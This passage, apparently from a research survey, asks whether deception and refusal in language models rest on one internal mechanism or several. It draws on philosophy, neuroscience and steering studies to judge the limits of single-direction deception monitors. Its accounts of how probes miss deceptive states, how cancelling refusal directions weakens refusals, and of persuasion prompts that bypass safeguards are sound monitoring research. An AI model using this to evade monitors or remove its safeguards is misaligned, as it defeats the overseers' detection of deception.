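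Putnam's argument depends on arbitrary lists of physical states, which Fodor refused to count as scientific kinds. David Chalmers, in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), replied that a real implementation must also match what the automaton *would* have done from other states and with other inputs. Putnam's labels are based on a single history of the rock, so they give no reason to expect a match in any other. Chalmers thought that very simple physical systems could still pass this test too easily, so he also required separate parts of the automaton's state to correspond to separate parts of the object.

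In *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, Polger and Shapiro (2023) point out that even digestion can be described as a function from undigested food to digested food, yet nobody thinks that is a good reason to call the stomach a computer. They also deny that a state is multiply realizable just because it is computational. Language models compute, but that alone is no evidence that they realize deception in more than one way.

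A version of Putnam's trick works with probes. In a space of 8,192 dimensions, a linear probe can perfectly separate up to 8,193 activations however they are labeled, unless the activations are arranged in a special way. The standard training set for deception probes has 306 pairs of texts. If each text supplied one activation, a probe could learn labels assigned by coin flip, so its success on those 612 activations would not be evidence that it detects deception. Testing the probe on new examples guards against this problem, much as Chalmers's condition guards against Putnam's trick.

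Stricter standards may still fail to single out one answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every candidate explanation. They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR on their own. They found many that did so without error, and the neurons in a single circuit could be interpreted in several consistent ways.

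Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching the network for its intermediate steps. XOR can be computed in more than one way, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". To test for a step, they copied part of the network's internal state from one run into another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms they tried matched perfectly, each in several places.

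The network has only four possible inputs, and all the explanations describe what it does with those four, so having several explanations doesn't mean that it computes XOR in different ways on different occasions. Likewise, a second direction that predicts deception in the same conversations as the first may be a second description of one state. Better evidence for two realizers would come from conversations in which only one of the directions is active, or from an experiment that blocks one and leaves the other working.

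The value of such an explanation also depends on which matches researchers allow. Most look for an algorithm's steps along directions or in subspaces. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that if the match may be any nonlinear function, however complicated, every network matches every algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. In one experiment, they found perfect matches in language models with random weights, even though untrained models cannot do the task, which was to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something from the other.

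A single flexible monitor that works in every context is therefore weak evidence that the concept has one realizer. The monitor may have learned a separate rule for each context, like the calculator monitor that checked the switch before choosing a register. Restricting monitors to reading along directions rules out most of these empty matches, provided that researchers test on new data, but the monitor then depends on the linear representation hypothesis being true of the concept.

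### A test for two directions

The question comes up in practice, since experiments on refusal have found different directions with the same effect on a model's behavior. Suppose an engineer has estimated one direction from conversations in which a model plays a trader and another from conversations in which it plays a spokesperson. It is reasonable to call them two realizers of deception, at the layer in question, if they pass four checks:

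1. One written definition of deception covers both sets of answers, applied by someone who hasn't seen the activations. The answers also don't differ in some other way, such as lying versus evading, that could explain the different directions.
2. The angle between the directions is clearly larger than the angle between two directions estimated from separate samples, of the same size, from just one of the roles.
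3. In new conversations, canceling each direction reduces deception in its own role, and canceling a random direction does not.
4. Replacing each direction's shift with the average of the two reduces deception in at least one role.

The fourth check tests whether the difference between the directions affects the model's behavior. For the invented pair, (3, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 2), the average is (3, 1, 1). The engineer takes an activation from a deceptive trading answer, subtracts (3, 2, 0) and adds (3, 1, 1). If only the first number matters, the model deceives as before. If deception in trading answers also depends on the second number, cutting that number from 2 to 1 should weaken it. When a later layer responds to a weighted sum that is equal for both directions, the average gives the same sum, so compensating states count as one realizer by this check. Aizawa would count more than one, but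 a monitor can read them all along one direction.

Failing the third check is not conclusive, since a backup realizer may keep the deception going.

A pair that passes all four checks may still need only one detector. The invented pair counts as two realizers if the model uses the second number in one role and the third in the other. But the first number shifts by 3 in both, so a monitor that reads only that number will detect both unless the number also varies widely among honest answers.

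## What brains show about many mechanisms for one function

Different structures in living things often do the same job. Biologists call this degeneracy, which Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally defined in 2001 as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or produce the same output. The genetic code is degenerate, for example, because several three-letter sequences of DNA can specify the same amino acid.

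Redundancy means having several copies of one structure, while degeneracy means having different structures that can do the same job. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper about the immune system, illustrates the difference with boats. A boat with two engines has redundancy, while a boat with sails and oars has degeneracy. Contaminated fuel can stop both engines, but a calm day stops only the sails. A lookout listening for engines at night will hear a boat with either engine running but not one being rowed. Similarly, a probe that reads one direction may miss a part of the model that adds its deception signal along another.

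### Twenty million versions of one circuit

Lobsters and crabs have a small group of neurons that drives the stomach muscles. The neurons fire in bursts, in a fixed order, and repeat the cycle about every one and a half seconds. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely an animal must tune this circuit's properties to produce a normal rhythm.

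They simulated a simplified circuit with three neurons and seven synapses, the connections through which one neuron affects another. They had five versions of two of the neurons and six of the third, which makes 150 combinations. Each synapse had five or six possible strengths, from zero to strong enough to control the receiving neuron almost completely. They simulated every combination of neuron versions and synapse strengths, a total of 20,250,000 circuits.

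About 4 million of these, or 20%, produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues compared their rhythms with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 features, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst. They called a circuit normal if all 15 features were within two standard deviations of the lobster average, and 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, met this standard.

The normal circuits had very little else in common. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength tested, from no connection to the maximum. The seventh had to be weak, as it is in real animals. Prinz and colleagues also picked out groups of circuits whose rhythms differed from a chosen example by less than 10% on every feature. Even within these groups, most synapses ranged from the weakest setting to the strongest.

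The settings still matter, since only about one combination in 45 worked. Circuits with identical synapses but different neurons could have completely different rhythms. A given synapse can have almost any strength in a normal circuit if the other settings compensate for it, as a wire's thickness can compensate for its length in Aizawa's example.

*Models Wagging the Dog* (Nowotny and Rabinovich) questions whether a database of simulations can show how animals build their circuits. But *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports that, in measurements of real animals, many important properties of the stomach circuit differ between individuals by a factor of two to six. That range is far smaller than in the simulations, but still large for animals with much the same rhythm.

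The circuit settings correspond to a language model's weights, and the rhythm corresponds to its activations. An electrode that detected the order and timing of the bursts could be used to identify the normal rhythm in all 452,516 circuits. So a huge number of different weight settings can produce the same function and still share one pattern of activity that a monitor could detect. The study covers differences between animals, or within one animal over its life, and gives no reason to think that a single circuit with fixed settings produces the same rhythm in different ways on different occasions.

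In Marder's later work, crabs kept up their stomach rhythm through large changes in temperature and acidity, but the rhythm broke down under extreme conditions, and the breakdowns revealed differences between the animals' circuits. This suggests caution when developers retrain a model, because the old and new versions might pass the same deception tests but behave differently under conditions the tests left out.

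### Do brains have common mechanisms?

The philosopher Carrie Figdor argued in 2010 that degeneracy makes multiple realization a serious empirical hypothesis about human brains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she used cognitive neuroscientists' definition, in which a mental function is degenerate if more than one kind of structure can support it. The structures may be in different people, or in one person at different times or at the same time.

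Figdor's evidence came from brain scans. The active brain areas sometimes differ between people doing the same task, and can differ even when one person repeats it. She did not count every such case as multiple realization. If one person remembers a phone number by its sound and another pictures the digits, their brains may differ because they are doing different things. She concluded only that multiple realization is a viable hypothesis.

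Jaegwon Kim and John Bickle drew the opposite conclusion from the success of neuroscience. Researchers study the visual system of macaque monkeys to learn about human vision, and scans of different people doing the same task often show activity in the same areas. Kim and Bickle argued that these methods should not work as well as they do if every species or every brain realized mental states in its own way. Brains can move a function to a new area after an injury, but the recovery follows a regular course and people usually perform worse than before, so whether the new area realizes the *same* function is debatable.

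Shapiro raised a similar doubt about an experiment on ferrets. Researchers rerouted nerve fibers early in the animals' development so that visual signals went to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could see, but not as well as ordinary ferrets. Shapiro argued that the differences between the rewired and ordinary brains explained only the differences in sight.

Bickle's main example was memory consolidation, the process that turns a short-term memory into a lasting one. He accepted that nervous systems differ greatly between species, but fruit flies, sea slugs and mice all use the same chain of molecules for this process. The chain ends with CREB, a protein that helps switch genes on. Animals bred with one altered protein in the chain have normal short-term memory but cannot form long-term memories.

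Bickle expected to find more such cases because proteins evolve slowly in the parts that matter most to their function, and more slowly still if they do basic jobs in many kinds of cell. Any mental state that affects behavior has to work through these basic proteins, so he thought its molecular mechanism was likely to be the same across species.

Aizawa replied in 2007 that the proteins in the chain, and the DNA that codes for them, differ between species. The problem of grain arises again here, because Bickle's claim is plausible if we describe the chain by what each molecule does, and Aizawa's is plausible if we describe it by each molecule's exact makeup.

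The argument from success is also weaker than it looks because averaging scans from many people brings out what their brains share and hides how they differ. The average can be consistent even when brain activity varies considerably between people, and even between one person's attempts at the same task.

A shared mechanism may also be useless for monitoring. Many kinds of cell use the molecules in Bickle's chain for other purposes, so their presence alone would not show that an animal was storing a memory. In a language model, honest and deceptive answers pass through the same layers and attention modules, so a monitor has to detect something that all the deceptive answers share and honest answers lack.

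### Detecting fear from brain scans

Neuroscientists have faced this requirement because they build detectors for mental states much as engineers build probes. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which reflect neural activity, in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Researchers use labelled scans to fit a weight for each voxel, just as engineers fit a linear probe's weight for each number in an activation.

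In *Neural Predictors of Fear Depend on the Situation*, Wang, Kragel and Satpute (2024) tested whether brain activity that predicts one kind of fear also predicts another. They scanned 21 people watching clips, each about 20 seconds long, of spiders, heights or tense social encounters, and had them rate their fear after each clip. The clips within each situation also varied, because the researchers wanted to predict how afraid someone was, not just whether a spider was on the screen.

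Wang and colleagues used a searchlight analysis, which trains and tests a predictor on one small region at a time across the whole brain. In the vast majority of regions that carried information about fear, the pattern that predicted fear depended on the situation. Satpute told Earth.com for *Spiders, heights or public speaking* that the amygdala, which popular accounts often call the brain's fear center, predicted fear of heights but not fear in some of the other situations. *Fear Related Psychophysiological Patterns are Situation and Individual Dependent* (2024), a companion study of the skin's electrical activity and the heart, found that those signals varied with the person as well as the situation.

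This is the closest parallel in neuroscience to the argument against a single-direction monitor, because it compares different contexts within the same brains. But 21 people is a small sample, and other researchers have built predictors that work more widely. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *A distributed fMRI-based signature for the subjective experience of fear*, trained a fear predictor on 67 people and tested it on separate groups of 20 and 31. They found that accurate prediction required many regions across the brain. *Distributed neural representations of conditioned threat in the human brain* combined scans from 1,465 people to build detectors that could distinguish threatening from safe cues in experiments with different designs.

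A simpler explanation for part of that success could be that experimenters often make a cue threatening by pairing it with an electric shock. *Relating experimentally-induced fear to pre-existing phobic fear in the human brain* points out that similar brain responses to such cues may then reflect the shared shock rather than fear in general.

The findings are also compatible because Wang and colleagues tested small regions, while Zhou and colleagues read the whole brain at once. A weighted sum over many regions can rise with every kind of fear even if no single region does, just as one direction can pick up two deception shifts at right angles. But training a predictor only on fear of heights would not give weight to regions that respond only to spiders or social threats, so the predictor would miss those fears.

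### The limits of a pain signature

The best-known brain-based detector is for physical pain. Tor Wager and colleagues published it in 2013 in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, after four experiments with 114 people. Like Zhou's fear detector, it is a fixed set of weights across much of the brain. In two of the experiments, it correctly identified at least 93% of the cases of painful heat and wrongly flagged at most 7% of the cases of harmless warmth.

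The pain detector did worse at telling physical pain from emotional pain. Its specificity fell to 73% when participants who had recently been through an unwanted breakup looked at photographs of their former partners. In 2014 Choong-Wan Woo, Wager and colleagues reported that the brain represents physical pain and social rejection in separate patterns, even though both activate some of the same regions. A detector that measures only how active those regions are could easily confuse the two.

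A different limit appeared in 2018, when Matthias Zunhammer and colleagues pooled data from 603 people who had received sham pain treatments. The placebos moderately reduced reported pain but hardly changed the signature. Perhaps placebos relieve pain through brain processes that the signature doesn't cover, in which case it misses part of what makes pain better or worse. Or perhaps they change what people report more than what they feel, in which case the reports are inaccurate. The scans alone can't show which explanation is right, and the same ambiguity arises whenever a deception probe's output doesn't match the label on an answer.

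### Detecting lies, or something that goes with them

The polygraph, the traditional lie detector, measures bodily arousal, which can rise for reasons other than lying. Researchers hoped that brain scans would detect the process of deception itself. In a review of that work, Farah and colleagues (2014) wrote that no method of lie detection had proved highly accurate. In 2012, two American courts excluded fMRI lie-detection evidence, one from a fraud case and the other from a murder trial, according to *fMRI and Lie Detection*.

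Lying tends to take more effort than telling the truth, so a detector trained on lies may be detecting effort rather than deception. Feng, Hung and Hsieh tried to avoid this problem in *Detecting spontaneous deception in the brain* by making lying and truth-telling equally difficult.

*Distinguishing deception from its confounds* (Lee, Niu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much such a confound can matter. Participants played a game in which one option paid them $10 and another player $7, while the other option reversed the amounts. The other player had to choose without seeing the payments. The participant sent a message saying which option would earn the other player more, so recommending the selfish option meant lying. In a control game with the same payments, the message said only which option the participant preferred, so a participant could be selfish without lying about the payments.

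Lee and colleagues trained a predictor on scans of 32 people from the lying game, tested it on the person left out, and repeated this until each of the 33 had been left out once. The predictor identified the lies for 26 of the 33 people (79%) when given one average scan of a person's lies and one of the same person's truths. It was barely better than guessing on single choices (AUROC 0.57).

They then applied the predictor to the control game without retraining it. It distinguished selfish choices from generous ones for 23 of the 33 people (70%), which is not significantly different from its success rate with lies. It did no better than chance at distinguishing lies from selfish but honest choices. Most of its apparent success at detecting lies could therefore have come from detecting selfishness, or something else the two games had in common.

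The researchers reduced the problem by removing from the predictor's weights the part that also predicted selfishness. As a simplified example, suppose there are two voxels, lying shifts their activity by (3, 2), honest selfishness shifts it by (1, 1), and the predictor's weights are (3, 2). An honest but selfish choice then raises the score by 3 + 2 = 5. Removing the overlap subtracts (2.5, 2.5) from the weights and leaves (0.5, −0.5). Selfishness now adds 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 to the score, while lying still adds 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

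The correction nearly eliminated the predictor's response to selfishness in the control game. The predictor could still distinguish lies from truths about as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.56, and it could now distinguish lies from honest selfishness, with an AUROC of 0.53. So the scans contained some information about deception beyond selfishness, but far too little for a practical lie detector. The correction accounted only for the confounds that the control game was designed to expose. A predictor that passes this test might still be responding to the effort of working out whether a message is true, because the control game did not require that effort.

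The fear and lie experiments show different ways a detector can fail. A fear predictor that works in only one situation misses cases, whereas a lie predictor that responds to selfishness raises false alarms. Such a confound can also make a detector appear to work across contexts. If the model has something to gain in every test of deception, a probe for self-interest might pass them all, and engineers might wrongly conclude that deception has one realizer. A control like Lee's would give the model the same incentive but let it pursue its goal honestly.

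### Where the comparison with language models breaks down

Brain scans are much cruder than recordings of a language model. A voxel typically contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, and the blood-oxygen signal lags several seconds behind their activity. A region may therefore carry information about fear that the scanner cannot detect. In a language model, engineers can record every activation at every layer and token. If a probe fails in a new context, they can rule out imprecise recording and look for the cause in the training examples, the choice of layer, the type of probe or the model itself.

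Engineers can also run the same model on two conversations that differ only in the sentence that provides a motive to lie, then compare the activations. The weights are the same in both runs, and the model has no memory of the first, but a person who plays Lee's game twice remembers the first round. Lee and colleagues had 40 choices per person in each game, while engineers can generate thousands of matched conversations. Engineers can also test a direction by steering, which has no equivalent in fMRI because fMRI only measures brain activity.

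Wang's comparison of situations within each person is more relevant to a monitor than differences between people are, because every copy of a released model has the same weights. Engineers can repeat that comparison on a model with far better measurements.

Better measurements do not provide better labels, however. Wang and colleagues could ask people how afraid they were, and Lee's participants could see the payments, so they knew which message was false. When a language model writes something false, it may be lying, playing a role or mistaken, and even a complete record of its activations is not labeled with which of these occurred.

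## Refusal: different directions with the same effect

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that this behavior is controlled by a single direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding the direction made models refuse even harmless requests, and canceling it made them refuse fewer harmful ones. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and reports that using up to five directions together added little.

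So one direction can be enough to control refusal, but other directions might control it too, and some refusals might not involve that direction at all. Refusal is a good behavior for studying this because, unlike deception, it is visible in the text. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) checked an automatic refusal detector against three human annotators. The detector matched the annotators on 96% of the responses on which they agreed with one another.

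### Cones and independent directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions instead of calculating them from averages. They started with a random direction and adjusted it until it controlled refusal as Arditi's did, while changing answers to harmless requests as little as possible. They then searched for cones of such directions. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few basis directions in which no weight is negative. For example, two basis directions at right angles form a quarter of a plane.

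They found cones with up to five basis directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As a cone's dimension grew, more of its directions worked poorly, especially in small models. Larger models may do better because their activations have more dimensions. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen has 5,120, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

The basic directions are at right angles, but they can still affect each other. Suppose an activation is (2, 1) and a later layer adds the first number to the second, giving (2, 3). Setting the first number to 0 beforehand leaves the second at 1 instead of 3. Wollschläger and colleagues found that canceling one refusal direction in a real model weakened the other in later layers, so two directions at right angles may be two steps of one process.

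They therefore proposed a stricter condition. Two directions are *representationally independent* if canceling either one doesn't change how closely the activations align with the other, at any layer examined. They found several refusal directions that nearly met this condition, and their effects on refusal added up. This is the best evidence that one model has several separate mechanisms for refusing harmful requests.

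However, such a search finds directions that control refusal when someone intervenes on them, and the model may rarely use them otherwise. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that specially constructed input text can move activations along one of these directions, but this doesn't show that the direction matters in everyday refusals. They also optimized every direction toward the same target responses, which may have limited how much the mechanisms they found could differ.

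### Harmfulness is not refusal

A direction that makes a model refuse may represent something other than refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) argues that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. The two are hard to tell apart because models mostly refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so Zhao and colleagues looked at harmful requests that models accepted and harmless ones they refused.

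Zhao and colleagues read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some fixed tokens that the chat format adds. At the end of the instruction, activations for harmful requests that the model went on to accept resembled those for other harmful requests. By the end of the prompt, they resembled those for other accepted requests. In Llama 2, the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1, according to the researchers' conference slides.

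Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests. To tell the two directions apart, the researchers asked models whether a request could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a request about baking a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

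A reader of the researchers' LessWrong post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that the researchers counted "No" as a refusal, although a model that truly refused would decline to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work in a "more shallow" way, by producing words that express refusal. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgment of harm, but weaker evidence about what the refusal direction represents.

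The post adds that harmfulness directions vary more between types of risk than refusal directions do. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo 1* reports that the directions for different types of harm never converge on a single direction during training, though they occupy a shared, structured space. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) finds that these directions also differ, but lie mostly in a small subspace with one dominant direction.

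### Eleven categories of refusal

Arditi's team studied harmful requests, but models also refuse for other reasons. Joad and colleagues compared 11 categories of requests. Six concern safety and content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two concern the model's limits: "unsupported" requests, such as transcribing a recording, and "humanizing" requests, which treat the model as a person. Two cover requests too incomplete or ambiguous to answer. The last comes from a test of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

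They estimated each category's direction in the same way as Arditi's team, from 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma 2 9B they did this at layer 20, just before the reply begins. The cosines between the resulting directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, but they varied widely:

| | Crime | Unsupported | Incomplete | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
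| Crime | | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Unsupported | | | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Incomplete | | | | −0.06 |

Sampling error alone can't explain these differences. When Joad and colleagues repeatedly estimated one category's direction from different samples, the average cosine similarity between the estimates was 0.97 to 0.99. Some of those samples overlapped because there were only 47 hate-speech prompts, but the results were similar for categories with 128 prompts. The near-zero values for over-refusal are harder to interpret because that category used its own harmless prompts while the other ten shared a set, which may account for part of the difference.

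The directions could also reflect the topics of the prompts. To check, the researchers rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, keeping each topic the same. They estimated a new direction from these and added it while the model responded to 50 harmful prompts. The number of refusals that cited the model's limits rose from 6 to 26. The directions therefore reflect the reason for refusing at least in part, though other rewrites had smaller effects and two had none.

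The 11 directions point different ways, but they had nearly the same effect when added to Gemma's activations. The test set contained 100 prompts that the model should refuse and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that it normally refused half of each. At full strength, every direction raised the refusal rate to at least 92% in both groups.

Much of this similarity comes from steering so strongly that the model refuses nearly every prompt. At 60% of that strength, the hate-speech direction still made Gemma refuse every harmless prompt, while the incomplete-request direction made it refuse only 47%. In Qwen-7B-Chat, the incomplete-request direction had almost no effect even at full strength.

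The directions also changed how the model refused. When Gemma was asked how to steal money from an old lady, the incomplete-request direction made it respond that it didn't understand, the humanizing direction made it respond that it was an AI and incapable of stealing, and a general safety direction made it call stealing illegal and immoral. In a larger test with the humanizing direction, all of Gemma's refusals cited its limits. The method was less precise in Llama 3 8B, where the most common reason for refusing was safety, at 48%.

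### Shared features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to see what the directions had in common. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large set, each with its own direction. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features (out of 16,384) whose activity most distinguished refused prompts from answered ones. At layer 20, any two categories shared between 767 and 977 of these features. They conclude that refusal has a shared core, plus features specific to certain styles and subjects.

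The lists probably share some core features, but how many is uncertain. The paper reports 893 features common to all 11 lists, which is impossible if two of the lists share only 767. Each list also has 1,000 features, while only about 91 are active at once in this autoencoder, so many of those listed may barely distinguish refusals from answers and could overlap for reasons unrelated to refusal. A shared feature may also have more than one meaning. A language model labelled feature 550 as requests for harmful public messages in one set of prompts and as requests for unsupported media in another.

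### Why many directions can push one switch

Suppose activations have three numbers, and a later layer makes the model refuse whenever the first exceeds 5. The second number makes it talk about safety, and the third makes it ask for more context. Take two directions of length 1:

- harmful requests: (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- incomplete requests: (0.6, 0, 0.8)

The two directions have a cosine of 0.36, so they are about 69 degrees apart. Starting from zero, adding 10 units of the first direction gives (6, 8, 0), and adding 10 units of the second gives (6, 0, 8). The model refuses both times, but in different words. A direction whose first number is 0.3 needs more than 16 units to have the same effect, which may be why some of Joad's directions had to be added in larger amounts.

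Two directions at right angles can trigger the same behavior. For example, (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0) have a cosine of zero, but both raise the first number, so both could trigger a behavior that depends on it. A random direction rarely does so by much when activations contain many numbers. In Gemma 2 9B, where they contain 3,584, a random direction's component along any given direction is typically about 1/√3584, or 0.017.

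Pushing a model's activations along a direction can also cause refusal indirectly. If a push along the harmfulness direction makes the model represent a request as dangerous, the model may then refuse in its usual way, although the direction itself does not represent refusal.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, investigated whether two types of refusal in Gemma have separate circuits or two classifiers that feed one shared refusal mechanism. They compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?", and found that the directions for the two types were about 75 degrees apart. Adding the harmful-request direction while the model declined questions about itself raised its use of phrases such as "harmful" and "I cannot provide" from about 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. The model usually still refused, and random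 directions did not increase its use of these phrases in the same way.

Khindkar and Povarova favor separate circuits as the explanation, because the effects of the two directions emerged at different layers. But the same pattern could also arise if two classifiers at different layers fed into one shared refusal mechanism. At layer 31, switching off features associated with harmful requests also affected refusals of questions about the model, which we would expect if the two kinds of refusal shared a final stage. The experiment used 10 prompts per category to find the directions and tested three of the model's 42 layers, which is too little to determine which explanation is correct.

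### One realizer, several realizers or several kinds of refusal

There are three ways to interpret these findings, and the criteria for different realizations help to distinguish them. Under these criteria, two states are different realizations only if they do the same job through relevantly different mechanisms, and those differences contribute to doing the job.

The different directions may share one realizer of refusal and vary only in style. In the three-number example, only the first number causes refusal, so the other two matter no more to refusing than a corkscrew's color matters to pulling corks. Joad's steering results and shared features support this reading, particularly for safety categories. The hate-speech and crime directions have a cosine similarity of 0.92, and both mostly produce refusals on safety grounds.

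The idea of a common switch is less convincing for the other categories. After Joad and colleagues canceled a safety direction in Gemma, the model declined few of the safety requests but still declined 34% to 45% of the requests in the four categories about its limits or unclear prompts. A common switch could still exist, because canceling one direction removes only part of what it shares with a distant direction, but the safety direction is not the single place where all these refusals happen.

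Wollschläger's independent directions make the best case that refusal has several realizers of one role. Each direction contributes to refusing the same kind of harmful request, so they don't differ only by subject. If they are separate realizers, they may all be active in one refusal, rather than a different one in each context. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) finds another kind of overlap in models that write out their reasoning, where the activations and the written reasoning jointly carry refusal. We lack evidence that a model relies on one of Wollschläger's directions in some ordinary conversations and on another in others.

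**Several kinds of refusal.** Asking for more context may be a different act from declining to help with a crime. If so, the two don't meet the requirement of doing the same job, and it is unsurprising that they have different directions. Joad's annotators disagreed on about 11% of responses, including replies that asked for clarification or stated a limitation before giving partial help.

Refusals that sound alike can differ internally. Wang, Miehling and colleagues told models to refuse every request, including harmless questions such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion. Directions taken from safety refusals had little effect on these refusals, and even five directions estimated for general refusal failed to control them reliably. However, the researchers estimated the safety directions from requests alone and the general ones from requests with completed replies, which may explain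 some of the difference in how well they worked.

Joad and colleagues found more direct support for this reading when they estimated a direction for harmless requests that the model wrongly refused, again by comparing them with harmless requests it answered. This direction's cosine with the direction for refused harmful requests was only about 0.10. Repeated estimates of each direction had average cosines of 0.77 and 0.92, so two noisy estimates of the *same* direction should have a cosine of about √(0.77 × 0.92), or 0.84. The usual "refusal direction" may therefore contain considerable information about harm. This fits poorly with Zhao's finding that, by the end of the prompt, wrongly refused harmless requests resemble refused harmful ones. The teams used different models and measures, and nobody has yet reconciled the results.

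The right interpretation probably depends on which two categories are compared. For hate speech and crime, the most plausible account is that refusal has one realizer and varies in style. Refusals of harmful requests and of incomplete requests look more like different kinds of refusal. It remains open whether a model also has several realizers for refusing harmful requests in ordinary use.

### Steering alike, detecting differently

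A direction steers well if adding it moves whatever later layers respond to. It detects well if real cases lie far enough along it, compared with innocent ones. In the three-number example, a typical harmful request might shift the activation by (6, 8, 0) and an incomplete one by (6, 0, 8). Along the harmful-request direction, they score:

harmful: 6 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.8 = 10
incomplete: 6 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3.6

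A monitor with a threshold of 5 flags the harmful request but not the incomplete one, even though adding 10 units of either direction makes the model refuse. A monitor that uses only the first number gives both requests a score of 6. Steering along the two original directions would not reveal this difference between the monitors.

The cosines Joad and colleagues measured in Gemma suggest that a detector built on one refusal direction could miss requests refused for other reasons. The general safety direction and the incomplete-request direction have a cosine of 0.13. If both kinds of request shift the activation by the same distance, the average incomplete request moves only 13% as far along the safety direction as the average safety request. The hate speech and crime directions have a cosine of 0.92, so one detector might well cover both. Joad and colleagues did not test the directions as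 detectors, and the results would also depend on how much scores vary among ordinary requests.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse, but the two differ when used to detect harmful requests. When a model in Zhao and colleagues' study accepts a harmful request, its internal state at the end of the prompt resembles its state for other accepted requests. A monitor for refusal would therefore tend to miss the request, while a monitor for harmfulness could still catch it. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness representation in Qwen2 and tested it on prompts that use persuasion to get past a model's safeguards. It classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to recognize unsafe content.

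If an engineer finds two directions that make a model lie equally often, they would still have to score each kind of lie along both directions before relying on just one.

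## Whether deception is one concept or several

The argument against a single-direction monitor rests on the assumption that the same concept, such as deceptive intent, is present in every context the monitor covers. This assumption is harder to check for deception than for refusal, because deception depends on what the speaker believes and wants.

### Lies, errors and misleading truths

Philosophers traditionally define deception as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver also believes to be false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, also gives a definition for AI systems, which may not have intentions or beliefs. Under this definition, deception is behavior that causes or prolongs false beliefs and happens because those beliefs serve the system's goals. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception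 Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

Lying means stating something one believes to be false. In an honest error, the speaker believes the false statement. In role-play, the speaker says things as a character and expects the audience to know this is a performance. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear.

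Berger's main example of deceiving without lying comes from the case *Bronston v. United States*. An examiner asked Bronston whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. When the examiner asked whether he had ever had any, he replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." That was true, but Bronston had also had personal accounts, and his answer suggested that he had not.

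| Case | Does the speaker believe the statement is false? | Is the speaker trying to cause a false belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lie | yes | yes |
| Honest error | no | no |
| Bronston's answer about the company | no | yes |
| An actor's false line | yes | no |
| A trained reflex to give a wrong answer | unclear | probably not |
| An honest answer after an instruction to lie | no | no |
| Agreeing with a user's mistake | sometimes | sometimes |

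Lying and deceiving overlap, but neither includes the other.

A model playing a company spokesperson could belong in the first row or the fourth. If the user wrote the role into the prompt, they know the lines are fiction. But if a company wrote it and its customers never see the prompt, the same lines deceive them. The two conversations might look almost identical, so a probe could separate them only if the model represents who is listening and what they know.

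Smith and colleagues illustrate the trained reflex with a model trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. Such a model is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything in particular.

An honest answer given after an instruction to lie is easy to classify, but researchers can mislabel it if they go by the instruction. When Berger told Mistral-7B, a small open model, to lie, it chose the honest reply to 42 of 97 questions. Labelling by the instruction would have counted those 42 replies as deceptive. The standard training pairs for deception probes are also labelled this way, which may partly explain the false alarm on the truthful Boeing spokesperson.

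### Truth probes and misleading answers

Many researchers hope to detect deception with a truth probe, which predicts whether the model represents a statement as true or false. Berger tested whether such probes would also detect answers like Bronston's.

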